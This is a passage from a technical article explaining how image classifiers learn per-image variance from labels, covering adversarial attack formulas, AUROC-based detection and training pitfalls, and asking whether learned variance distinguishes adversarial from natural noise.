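# Learned Variance in Image Classifiers and Whether It Can Tell Adversarial Noise from Natural Noise

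## Class scores, two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of noise

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Some classifiers also output a variance, which estimates how much noise there is in the scores for that picture. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) proposed a way for a classifier to learn the variance from ordinary class labels, so nobody has to supply a correct variance for any image.

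A variance of this kind should rise when the picture is noisy. The noise can be natural, such as grain from a camera sensor, or adversarial, meaning a small change computed to make the classifier wrong. No published experiment appears to test directly whether a trained variance output responds differently to the two, so any answer has to rely on the mathematics of the training loss and on experiments with related quantities.

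Suppose we make two copies of a cat photograph with pixel values from 0 to 255. In the first copy, we add or subtract 4 at random from every pixel value, which crudely imitates sensor noise. In the second, we also add or subtract 4 everywhere, but choose each sign to increase the classifier's error. Except where values would go past 0 or 255, every pixel value changes by the same amount in both copies, so any measure of the noise's size gives the same result. A person sees the same cat in both, perhaps slightly grainy. The classifier will probably still label the first copy "cat" and may well label the second "dog". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than randomly perturbed ones, even when the random noise is much larger. It is less clear whether the classifier's own noise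 estimate would differ between the two copies.

### From class scores to entropy

Suppose the list has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and that for the original photograph the network puts out the scores 2, 1 and 0. These raw scores are the *logits*. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

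Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. The *margin* is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. A positive margin means that the classifier has classified the image correctly.

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For classifiers this is usually the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. With natural logarithms, the loss on the cat is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If the label had been fox, the loss for the same output would have been 2.41.

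*Predictive entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy for the cat is 0.83. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when each class has a third.

Unlike the loss, the entropy does not depend on the label. If a perturbation changes the logits for the same cat to 1, 6 and 0, the network gives dog a probability of 0.991. The margin drops to −5 and the loss rises to 5.01, but the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.06, so by entropy alone the wrong answer looks much safer than the right one did.

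### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The standard example, which *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) also uses, is a model that predicts flips of a fair coin. The best it can do is give heads and tails a probability of one half each, and training on more flips will not improve its predictions. In images, the equivalent is a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, or an object too blurred by motion to recognize.

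Statisticians call such noise *homoscedastic* if its amount is the same for every input and *heteroscedastic* if it differs from input to input. Kendall and Gal illustrate heteroscedastic noise with a network that estimates depth from a photograph. The network should give confident estimates for a highly textured scene with strong vanishing lines, but not for a featureless wall. The learned variance is an attempt to measure heteroscedastic aleatoric uncertainty.

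*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will still give a chest X-ray two probabilities that add up to one, but its training did not constrain them, and another network that does equally well on cats and dogs might give quite different ones. Kendall and Gal show a milder case, in which a street-scene model fails to mark out a footpath and its epistemic uncertainty rises there but its aleatoric uncertainty does not. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, so a learned variance may not work as a general detector of abnormal inputs.

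Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that goes away with more data, but the data have to be relevant. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. All the training inputs are at one location, where the labels are coin flips. At a second location, the label equals a hidden bit. Samples from the first location give no information about that bit, however many there are, but a single sample from the second reveals it. Similarly, more cat photographs will not reduce a classifier's epistemic uncertainty about X-rays.

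The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a digit that is ambiguous in a small scan might be obvious in a larger one, so one could attribute the uncertainty to the data or to the choice of scan.

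### Splitting the entropy

Predictive entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty together. To separate them, researchers use several plausible models instead of one and look at whether they agree. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the class probabilities that $M$ such models give for an image, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

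The mutual information $I$ is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Dropout produces the sampled models by switching off a random subset of units on each pass, so twenty passes through one network act like single passes through twenty slightly different networks. An ensemble requires more computation because it consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

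Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two classes. If both give 50/50, their average is 50/50 with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If the models instead make confident but opposite predictions, 99/1 and 1/99, the average is still 50/50 with an entropy of 0.69. But each model's own entropy is only 0.06, so the remaining 0.64 is mutual information.

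Smith and Gal tested this behaviour by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending them in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that reduces images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, gives plausible but ambiguous digits. Blending them pixel by pixel gives images that resemble nothing in the training set. With both methods, predictive entropy rose wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly flat for the plausible digits and peaked for the pixel blends, as the theory predicts.

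The estimate is still only as good as the sample of models. The same authors found "holes", regions where their dropout network classified nonsense images with high confidence. Mutual information can also stay low when every sampled model spreads its probability widely but in a different pattern, a weakness for which Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues. Young proves that the disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. He also finds that, under other training conditions, the disagreement is just noise left over from the random starting weights.

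Expected entropy and learned variance are both called "aleatoric uncertainty", but they are different quantities, so an experiment on one does not test the other. Expected entropy is computed from the probabilities, after the softmax, and any classifier has one. For a single network without dropout, it equals the predictive entropy, and the mutual information is zero. Learned variance describes noise around the logits, before the softmax, and only a network with an extra output trained to predict it, called a *variance head*, has one.

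### Natural noise and attacks

*Natural noise* means any degradation that nobody chose in order to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard collection of it, with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, adds an independent random draw to each pixel:

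$$x' = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

where $x$ is the image and $s$ sets the strength. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light itself and impulse noise from bit errors, which flip scattered pixels to extreme values. The collection also has several kinds of blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and the artefacts that JPEG compression leaves behind.

For natural noise, it makes sense to measure a classifier's average performance over the corruptions it is likely to meet, while for adversarial noise the relevant measure is its worst-case performance over every perturbation of permitted size. The size has to be limited because an adversary could otherwise replace the cat with a dog. The usual limit, $\epsilon$, is the most that any single pixel value may change, so the two copies of the cat photograph both have $\epsilon = 4$. Papers that scale pixel values from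 0 to 1 would write the same limit as 4/255, or about 0.016, so it helps to check the scale before comparing numbers from different studies.

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, and move every pixel by the full budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

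Here $y$ is the true class. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with an $\epsilon$ no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

An iterated attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

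Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method (BIM). They set the step $\alpha$ to one grey level, and their rule would give five steps for the cat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no other attack using only gradients is likely to do much better.

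In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, training on random noise barely protected a network against adversarial noise of the same size $\epsilon$. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their one-step adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise helped so little because the effects of random signs mostly cancel out, whereas those of computed signs add up.

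Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses *white-box* for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and *black-box* for one with little or none, who may only be able to send queries. An *adaptive attack* is designed with the defence in mind. If the system has a detector, the attacker tries to evade it and fool the classifier at the same time. NIST lists many defences that seemed effective against standard attacks but then failed against adaptive ones, and it cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them.

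### Reading an AUROC

A detector gives each image a score and flags those above some threshold. Since the choice of threshold is arbitrary, studies usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the AUROC is also the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here the positives are adversarial images. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

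Suppose the score is entropy, three adversarial images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three other images score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image has the higher score in only one of the nine pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11. Flagging low scores instead of high ones raises it to 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the score separates the two groups well, but adversarial images tend to have the lower scores. An AUROC of 0.5 is useless because it stays at 0.5 when the score is reversed.

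Smith and Gal used predictive entropy to detect iterated attacks on a cats-and-dogs classifier with dropout and got AUROCs between about 0.04 and 0.07, because the adversarial images had *lower* entropy than nearly all the others. Reversing the score would give 0.93 or better, but one would have to know beforehand to reverse it. For the one-step attack, the AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.51, close to guessing in either direction. The other images were a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise, so the figures do not isolate the comparison between adversarial and noisy images.

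A high AUROC can also be misleading when one group is much larger than the other, as *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns. If 100 images in 100,000 were adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

### Hard, unfamiliar or tampered with

These methods can help answer at least three different questions about an image, which people often confuse: whether the classifier is likely to get it wrong, whether it is unlike the training data, and whether somebody tampered with it. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the same AUROC formula for detecting outliers and for detecting misclassified images, with only the label changed.

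Difficulty, unfamiliarity and tampering do not always occur together. A natural scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 is hard to classify, but it is familiar and nobody has tampered with it. The chest X-ray is unfamiliar, but it has not been tampered with either. An adversarial image of a cat has been tampered with, yet a human can classify it easily, and the classifier may give its wrong answer with very low entropy. Some attacks also fail. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their procedure generates "adversarial", including those the classifier still gets right, whereas other studies count only the successes.

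Tampering differs from the others because it concerns an image's history, which the pixels may not reveal. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed the samples it marked as uncertain to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 of these. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without computing any gradients, and blur is usually classed as natural noise.

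The learned variance is trained to reflect whether an image is hard to classify because the data are noisy. It can help detect tampering only if an attack happens to raise or lower it in a way that ordinary noise does not.

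## How a network learns a variance for each image

The method for learning a variance from ordinary labels comes from regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. It is easier to follow in that setting. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trace the method to Nix and Weigend (1994).

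### Regression

Take a network that estimates how far away an object is, in metres. Besides its estimate $\hat y$, it outputs a variance $\sigma^2$, and we treat the true distance $y$ as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Training should make the observed distances as probable as possible, which is the same as making minus the logarithm of their probability density as small as possible. If $r = y - \hat y$ is the error of the estimate (the *residual*), and we leave out a constant, the loss is

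$$L = \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

As the variance grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. To find where they balance, differentiate with respect to $\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{dL}{d\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

This derivative is negative when $\sigma^2$ is below $r^2$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $\sigma^2 = r^2$. If the estimate is off by 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 at $\sigma^2 = 1$, about 1.19 at $\sigma^2 = 4$ and about 1.51 at $\sigma^2 = 16$. A variance four times too small therefore gives a higher loss than one four times too large.

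The network gives similar outputs for images it represents similarly, so it cannot set the variance separately for each training image unless it memorises them. For a group of similar images, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared residual. If the residuals are 1 and 3, that is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Training therefore needs no variance labels. For a new photograph, whose residual is unknown, the network can still output the squared error that was typical for similar photographs in training.

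In practice, networks usually output $s = \log\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ itself, which turns the loss into

$$L = \frac{1}{2}e^{-s}r^2 + \frac{1}{2}s$$

Kendall and Gal give two reasons for having the network predict the logarithm of the variance. The last layer can produce any real number, including negative ones, and the exponential turns all of them into valid variances. The formula also no longer divides by the variance, so a variance close to zero can't cause a division by zero.

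For their depth estimates, they replaced the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which penalises the absolute residual instead of its square, because they found this usually works better for images. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured distances, learning the variance cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which depends more on the largest mistakes, hardly changed (from 3.92 to 3.93).

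### Loss attenuation

The variance also affects how the network learns the estimate. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat y$ is $-r/\sigma^2$, so a residual of 2 gives a gradient of size 2 when the variance is 1, but only 0.5 when the variance is 4. Images with a high variance therefore have less influence on training, which Kendall and Gal call *learned loss attenuation*. For example, if a laser scanner often returned nonsensical readings for shiny surfaces, the network could learn to give those surfaces a high variance, so that the readings would do less damage to its other estimates.

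The $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$ term discourages the network from giving every image a high variance. Without it, the network could bring the loss to zero by making every variance infinite. Raising the variance from 1 to 100 adds 2.3 to this term, which lowers the total loss for an image with a residual of 10 but raises it for one with a residual of 0.5.

### Noise on the logits

Classification has no residual, because one can't subtract a prediction from a label such as "cat". Kendall and Gal point out that every classifier already has some input-dependent uncertainty, since its probabilities differ from image to image. They put the noise on the logits, which are real numbers like the outputs of a regression network.

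1. The network outputs a logit $f_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each class $c$.
2. The computer draws $T$ sets of standard normal random numbers $\epsilon_t$, with one number per class, and forms $T$ noisy copies of the logits, $f + \sigma\epsilon_t$.
3. The softmax function turns each noisy copy into probabilities.
4. The $T$ probabilities of the labelled class are averaged, and the loss is minus the logarithm of this average.

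In one formula, with $y$ for the labelled class:

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}(f + \sigma\epsilon_t)_y\right)$$

Kendall and Gal call their equation 12 a loss, but as printed it is a log-likelihood, which training should maximise. It needs a minus sign before it can be used in software that minimises a loss.

The cat photograph from the previous section had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. If every $\sigma_c$ is 1 and the noise is drawn only twice, as (−0.5, 1, 0.2) and (0.5, −1, −0.2), the noisy logits are (1.5, 2, 0.2) and (2.5, 0, −0.2). These give cat probabilities of 0.342 and 0.870. The average is 0.606, so the loss for the label "cat" is 0.50, compared with 0.41 without noise. If an annotator had mislabelled the photograph "dog", the noise would have lowered the loss from 1.41 to 1.15.

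The loss averages the probabilities over the noise draws before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose there are two classes and a margin of 2, and noise either adds 2 to the margin or subtracts 2 from it. The probability of the true class is then either 0.982 or 0.5, which averages to 0.741. For a wrong label, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.741) = 1.35, well below the 2.13 without noise. If we instead calculated a loss for each draw and averaged the losses, the result would be 2.36, which is higher than without noise. The loss for a correct label would also rise, from 0.13 to 0.36. In general, the logarithm of a softmax probability is a concave function of the logits, so noise can only lower its average. A network trained on averaged losses would therefore learn to set its variance to zero.

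The sampling adds little computation, since the image goes through the network only once and only the last step uses the random draws. Kendall and Gal describe the extra computation as negligible, whereas 50 dropout samples often made their segmentation network about 50 times slower. Training works as usual because the random numbers come from a fixed distribution, so each noisy logit is a smooth function of $f$ and $\sigma$, and gradients can be computed for both.

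### A two-class example

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the two noisy scores with their difference. The mean of this difference is the margin $m$, and its variance is $v$. If the noise on the two scores is independent, $v$ is the sum of their variances.

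The probability of the true class is then the average of the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, over a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This average has no exact formula, but there is a convenient approximation:

$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) explains where the expression above comes from. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal curve once we rescale one so that their slopes match at zero. The average of the cumulative normal curve over normal noise does have an exact formula, and converting the result back to a sigmoid gives the expression.

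The variance thus shrinks the margin before the sigmoid. For $m = 2$:

| | $v = 0$ | $v = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.881 | 0.728 |
| Loss if the label is correct | 0.127 | 0.318 |
| Loss if the label is wrong | 2.127 | 1.301 |

The larger variance costs 0.191 for every correct label and saves 0.826 for every wrong one. These balance when the share of wrong labels is 0.191/(0.191 + 0.826), or about 19%. So if the margin stays at 2, a variance of 8 gives a lower average loss than no variance once more than about 19% of the labels on such images are wrong. At 27%, a variance of about 8 is the best possible, because the predicted probability then matches the share of correct labels. (Lowering the margin to 0.98 with no variance would give the same probability, so the labels may not determine the variance.)

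Loss attenuation also occurs here. A wrong label produces a gradient of 0.88 on the margin when $v = 0$, but only 0.36 when $v = 8$, so a high variance reduces the damage from wrong labels. The gradient from a correct label barely changes, from 0.12 to 0.13.

Unlike the regression loss, this loss has no separate penalty for a large variance. A large variance raises the loss only by lowering the probability assigned to correct labels. As $v$ grows, the predicted probability approaches one half and the loss approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, whatever the label, whereas the regression penalty keeps growing.

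### The gains in 2017

Kendall and Gal tested their classification loss on semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel rather than to the whole image. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area the two cover together. Learning the variance raised the IoU from 67.1 to 67.4 on CamVid, which has street scenes with 11 classes, and from 36.5 to 37.1 on NYUv2, which has indoor scenes with 40 classes. Combining learned variance with dropout gave scores of 67.5 and 37.3.

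These gains are small, and the paper gives only one figure for each model, without showing how much the figures would vary between training runs. Collier and colleagues later trained 25 networks of each kind on two other segmentation datasets and found no gain from the same loss. On the Cityscapes validation images, the ordinary networks scored 74.24 and those with a learned variance scored 74.22. On PASCAL VOC, the scores were 84.89 and 84.55.

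### Temperature

Collier and colleagues thought the method was missing a setting. They start from a model of how labels arise, taken from econometrics. Each class has a score, random noise changes the scores, and the label is the class with the highest resulting score. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same spread for every class and every image, then the probability of each label is exactly the softmax of the original scores. An ordinary classifier can therefore be seen as already assuming homoscedastic noise.

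If the noise is normal and its spread varies between images, there is no exact formula for the probability that each class has the highest score. Drawing many samples and counting how often each class wins gives an estimate, but small changes to the network usually leave the count unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. The softmax can serve as a smooth substitute for picking the highest score. Dividing the scores by a *temperature* $\tau$ first controls how closely the softmax approximates that choice. For scores of 1.0 and 0.8, it gives the higher one a probability of 0.55 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.88 at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature brings the result closer to the assumed model but makes the gradients noisier.

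Kendall and Gal's method is the special case $\tau = 1$, which was a poor choice in several experiments. On ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images in 21,843 classes, an ordinary network and one with a learned variance at $\tau = 1$ both had an average accuracy of 0.459. With $\tau = 0.15$, the learned-variance network reached 0.468. Tuning the ordinary network's temperature raised its accuracy to 0.463, so part of the gain came from having another setting to tune. With tuned temperatures, the segmentation scores also rose, to 75.32 on Cityscapes and 85.89 on PASCAL VOC.

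The best temperature varied widely. It was 3 for a set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 10 for a set of house numbers (SVHN), after the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels in both. This makes it risky to compare learned variances between models, because dividing all the logits, standard deviations and the temperature by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the variance 100 times smaller.

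### Noise that classes share

So far, the noise on each class has been independent of the noise on the others, but real labelling errors are correlated between similar classes. An annotator who is unsure about a dog's breed will hesitate between two or three similar breeds. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the network also output covariances, which describe how the noise on one class varies with the noise on another.

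The difficulty is the number of covariances. With 1,000 classes, there are about 500,000 distinct entries in the table of variances and covariances (the covariance matrix) for each image. The paper approximates the matrix as

$$\Sigma(x) = V(x)V(x)^\top + \text{diag}\big(d(x)^2\big)$$

where $V(x)$ has one row per class and only a few columns, 15 in the case of ImageNet. To draw a sample, the computer takes 15 random numbers that all the classes share, and $V(x)$ sets how strongly each of them moves each class. It then adds independent noise of size $d(x)$ to each class. The network has to output only 16,000 numbers per image. For ImageNet-21k, even this method would have needed over 2.2 billion extra parameters, so the researchers kept most of $V$ the same for all images and let the network only rescale it, which reduced the number to 44.8 million.

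The researchers tested the method on the standard version of ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-152, a large image classifier, got 76.7% of the validation images right. Adding a separate variance for each class raised this to 78.7%, and adding covariances as well raised it to 79.3%. Each figure is an average over five training runs of 270 passes through the training set, and the differences are several times larger than the spread between runs. Most of the gain comes from the variances alone. The gain is also much clearer than any in the 2017 segmentation results, although here the researchers had tuned the temperature (to 0.9).

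The covariances themselves look sensible. Averaged over the validation images, the largest ones belong to pairs such as partridge and ruffed grouse (−0.46), tape player and cassette player (−0.34), and French bulldog and Boston terrier (0.27). The sign matters, because with covariance $c$ the variance of the difference between two scores is

$$v = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c$$

A negative covariance between two classes' logits makes the difference between them noisier, so the label switches between the two classes more often. A positive covariance means the two logits tend to rise and fall together relative to the other classes. The variance of a single logit therefore does not measure how uncertain the choice between two classes is.

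*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) moved the noise back one more step, from the logits to the features that the last layer uses to calculate them. A ResNet-152 has 2,048 of these features, however many classes there are. The existing last layer carries the noise over to the logits, so the number of extra parameters no longer depends on the number of classes. On ImageNet-21k, the top prediction of an ordinary ResNet-152 with 102.9 million parameters was correct for 46.1% of images. With noise on the logits, the share was 47.5% and the network had 193.5 million parameters. With noise on the features, the share was 48.6% and the network had 111.4 million.

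However, the gains depend on the network. With a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, the corresponding figures were 47.2%, 47.1% and 47.4%. The 2023 method also learns the temperature during training, so there is no need to search for a good value. The paper shows that this works when the network goes through a very large dataset only a few times, but helps less when longer training leads to overfitting.

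Moving the noise from the logits to the features makes the variance of each logit harder to obtain. The network outputs a covariance matrix $\Sigma'$ for the features, and the logits have covariance $W^\top\Sigma' W$, where $W$ contains the weights of the last layer. The method never calculates this second matrix, so anyone who wants to use the variance of the "cat" logit as a warning signal has to calculate it separately.

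### Doing without samples

All these classifiers need random samples, in training and afterwards, because no formula gives the average of a softmax over normal noise. Drawing 1,000 samples adds about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, and proportionally more to that of small networks on small devices. Sampling also makes the output slightly random.

Their alternative is to replace the softmax. They apply the sigmoid to each logit separately and then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The approximation from the two-class example now works for each class:

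$$q_c = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{f_c}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_c^2/8}}\right), \qquad p_c \approx \frac{q_c}{\sum_k q_k}$$

A second version uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid, which makes each $q_c$ exact. In both versions, dividing by the total introduces an error, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The error disappears if the total is the same in every sample.

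Training uses the $q_c$ directly, and treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $y$ again for the labelled class, the loss is

$$L = -\log q_y - \sum_{c \neq y}\log(1 - q_c)$$

The formulas use only the variances, so the network doesn't need to output covariances. Without covariances, it can't represent the confusion between two classes, such as two breeds of dog, as a relationship between their scores.

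The researchers compared the sampling-free versions with the softmax version of the 2021 classifier, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and five training runs per method. The sampling-free versions were at least as accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The loss changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the new treatment of the variance. The paper reports that the yes-or-no loss also improves ordinary networks that have no variance.

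It also includes a test of whether the classifier can tell ordinary ImageNet images from ones that software had corrupted at the mildest level of Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. For the cumulative-normal version with a learned variance, the entropy of the final probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.628. The best score, an expected entropy from a distribution fitted to the network's output, reached 0.635. Both results are only slightly better than guessing, and both scores are entropies, not the learned variance itself.

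### When training goes wrong

If the network fits a training example exactly, the residual in the regression loss is 0 and the loss is just $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$, which has no lower limit. Training then keeps pushing the variance towards zero, and the network becomes overconfident. Seitzer and colleagues describe overconfident variances as a known problem and mention two earlier remedies. Detlefsen and colleagues (2019) replaced the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the variance, and Stirn and Knowles (2020) put a prior on the variance.

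Seitzer and colleagues warn that learning a variance can also ruin the estimate. They trained a small network to fit a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). When trained with ordinary squared error, the network fitted the curve as well as possible after 100,000 updates. With the loss that includes a variance, it still fitted only part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a high variance for the rest. Changing the network size, learning rate or optimiser did not reliably solve the problem.

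Loss attenuation can keep a network from correcting a bad fit. Early in training, the network fits some parts of the curve better than others, and the variance soon adjusts to match the squared residuals. A point with a residual of 2 then has a variance of about 4 and a gradient of 2/4 = 0.5. A point with a residual of 0.01 has a variance of about 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. The well-fitted point therefore has 200 times as much influence as the badly fitted one, so the bad fit hardly improves and the variance there stays high.

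Attenuation is useful if the residual is large because the data are noisy, but harmful if the network just hasn't learned that part of the data yet. The loss treats both cases the same way. In a simulation of an object that an agent can push, the network in effect ignored some data points by giving them a high variance. These were the most important points because they captured the physical interactions.

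Their remedy, which they call β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each data point by a power of its own variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2\right)$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the network can't reduce the loss by changing the factor. The gradient with respect to the estimate has size $|r|/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and with $\beta = 1$, the network learns the estimate exactly as it would from the squared error. The researchers recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. In the example above, both points would then have a gradient of size 1.

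With $\beta = 0.5$, the network learned the sine curve without difficulty. The typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in the pushing simulation, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in a simulated robot arm's pick-and-place task. On NYUv2 depth estimates, the error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood, which also measures how well the variance fits the errors, worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. Methods based on Student's t-distribution generally had better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate estimates.

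None of these experiments involved classifiers, and the logit-noise loss should be less prone to this failure. In the two-class formula, the gradient on the margin is never larger than 1, however small the variance. Images that the network classifies well therefore cannot dominate training the way well-fitted examples do in regression.

A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose the network gives a margin of −2 to a correctly labeled image of an unusual cat. The loss is 2.127, the same as for an ordinary image with a margin of 2 and a wrong label. Raising the variance to 8 again lowers the loss to 1.301 and the gradient from 0.88 to 0.36, so the network can treat a difficult image as a noisy one and learn less from it.

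Memorising the training set would instead push the variance towards zero. If the network's top class matches every training label, including the wrong ones, any variance only raises the loss in the two-class formula. The 2021 ImageNet results suggest that this does not usually happen, at least at that scale. When Collier and colleagues tripled the length of training, the share of images with the labelled class among the top five predictions fell from 93.0% to 92.9% for the ordinary network, but rose from 94.3% to 94.5% for the network with variances and covariances. The researchers attribute this to less overfitting to noisy labels.

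## What the learned variance measures

Kendall and Gal describe aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion noise. In a classifier, the learned variance may not show how noisy an image is, because the training data consist of both images and labels, and "noise" could mean at least three things.

*Pixel noise* is random error in the image, such as camera grain. *Label noise* means that the label is hard to predict from the image, even for somebody who knows exactly how often images like it get each label. It includes annotators' mistakes and ambiguous images. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls this "aleatoric" uncertainty. *Model ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, means that the network cannot predict the label well, although a better-trained one could.

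Pixel noise and label noise can be impossible to tell apart from the data. *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct output equals the input, and the recorded value of each contains noise with a variance of 2. The difference between the recorded values has a variance of 4. Someone who sees only these values could attribute all of that variance to the input, all of it to the output, or some to each. The usual regression loss avoids the problem by assuming that the input has no noise.

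### Three hard cases

The classification loss depends on the label and on the logits and standard deviations that the network outputs for the image. It includes no comparison with a cleaner version of the image, so pixel noise can affect what the variance head learns only through the noise's connection with the labels.

If the training set has thousands of grainy photographs that each obviously show a cat, and annotators labelled all of them "cat", the best variance is zero, however heavy the grain. As in the earlier two-class example, a higher variance raises the loss on correct labels, and here there are no wrong labels on which it could lower the loss.

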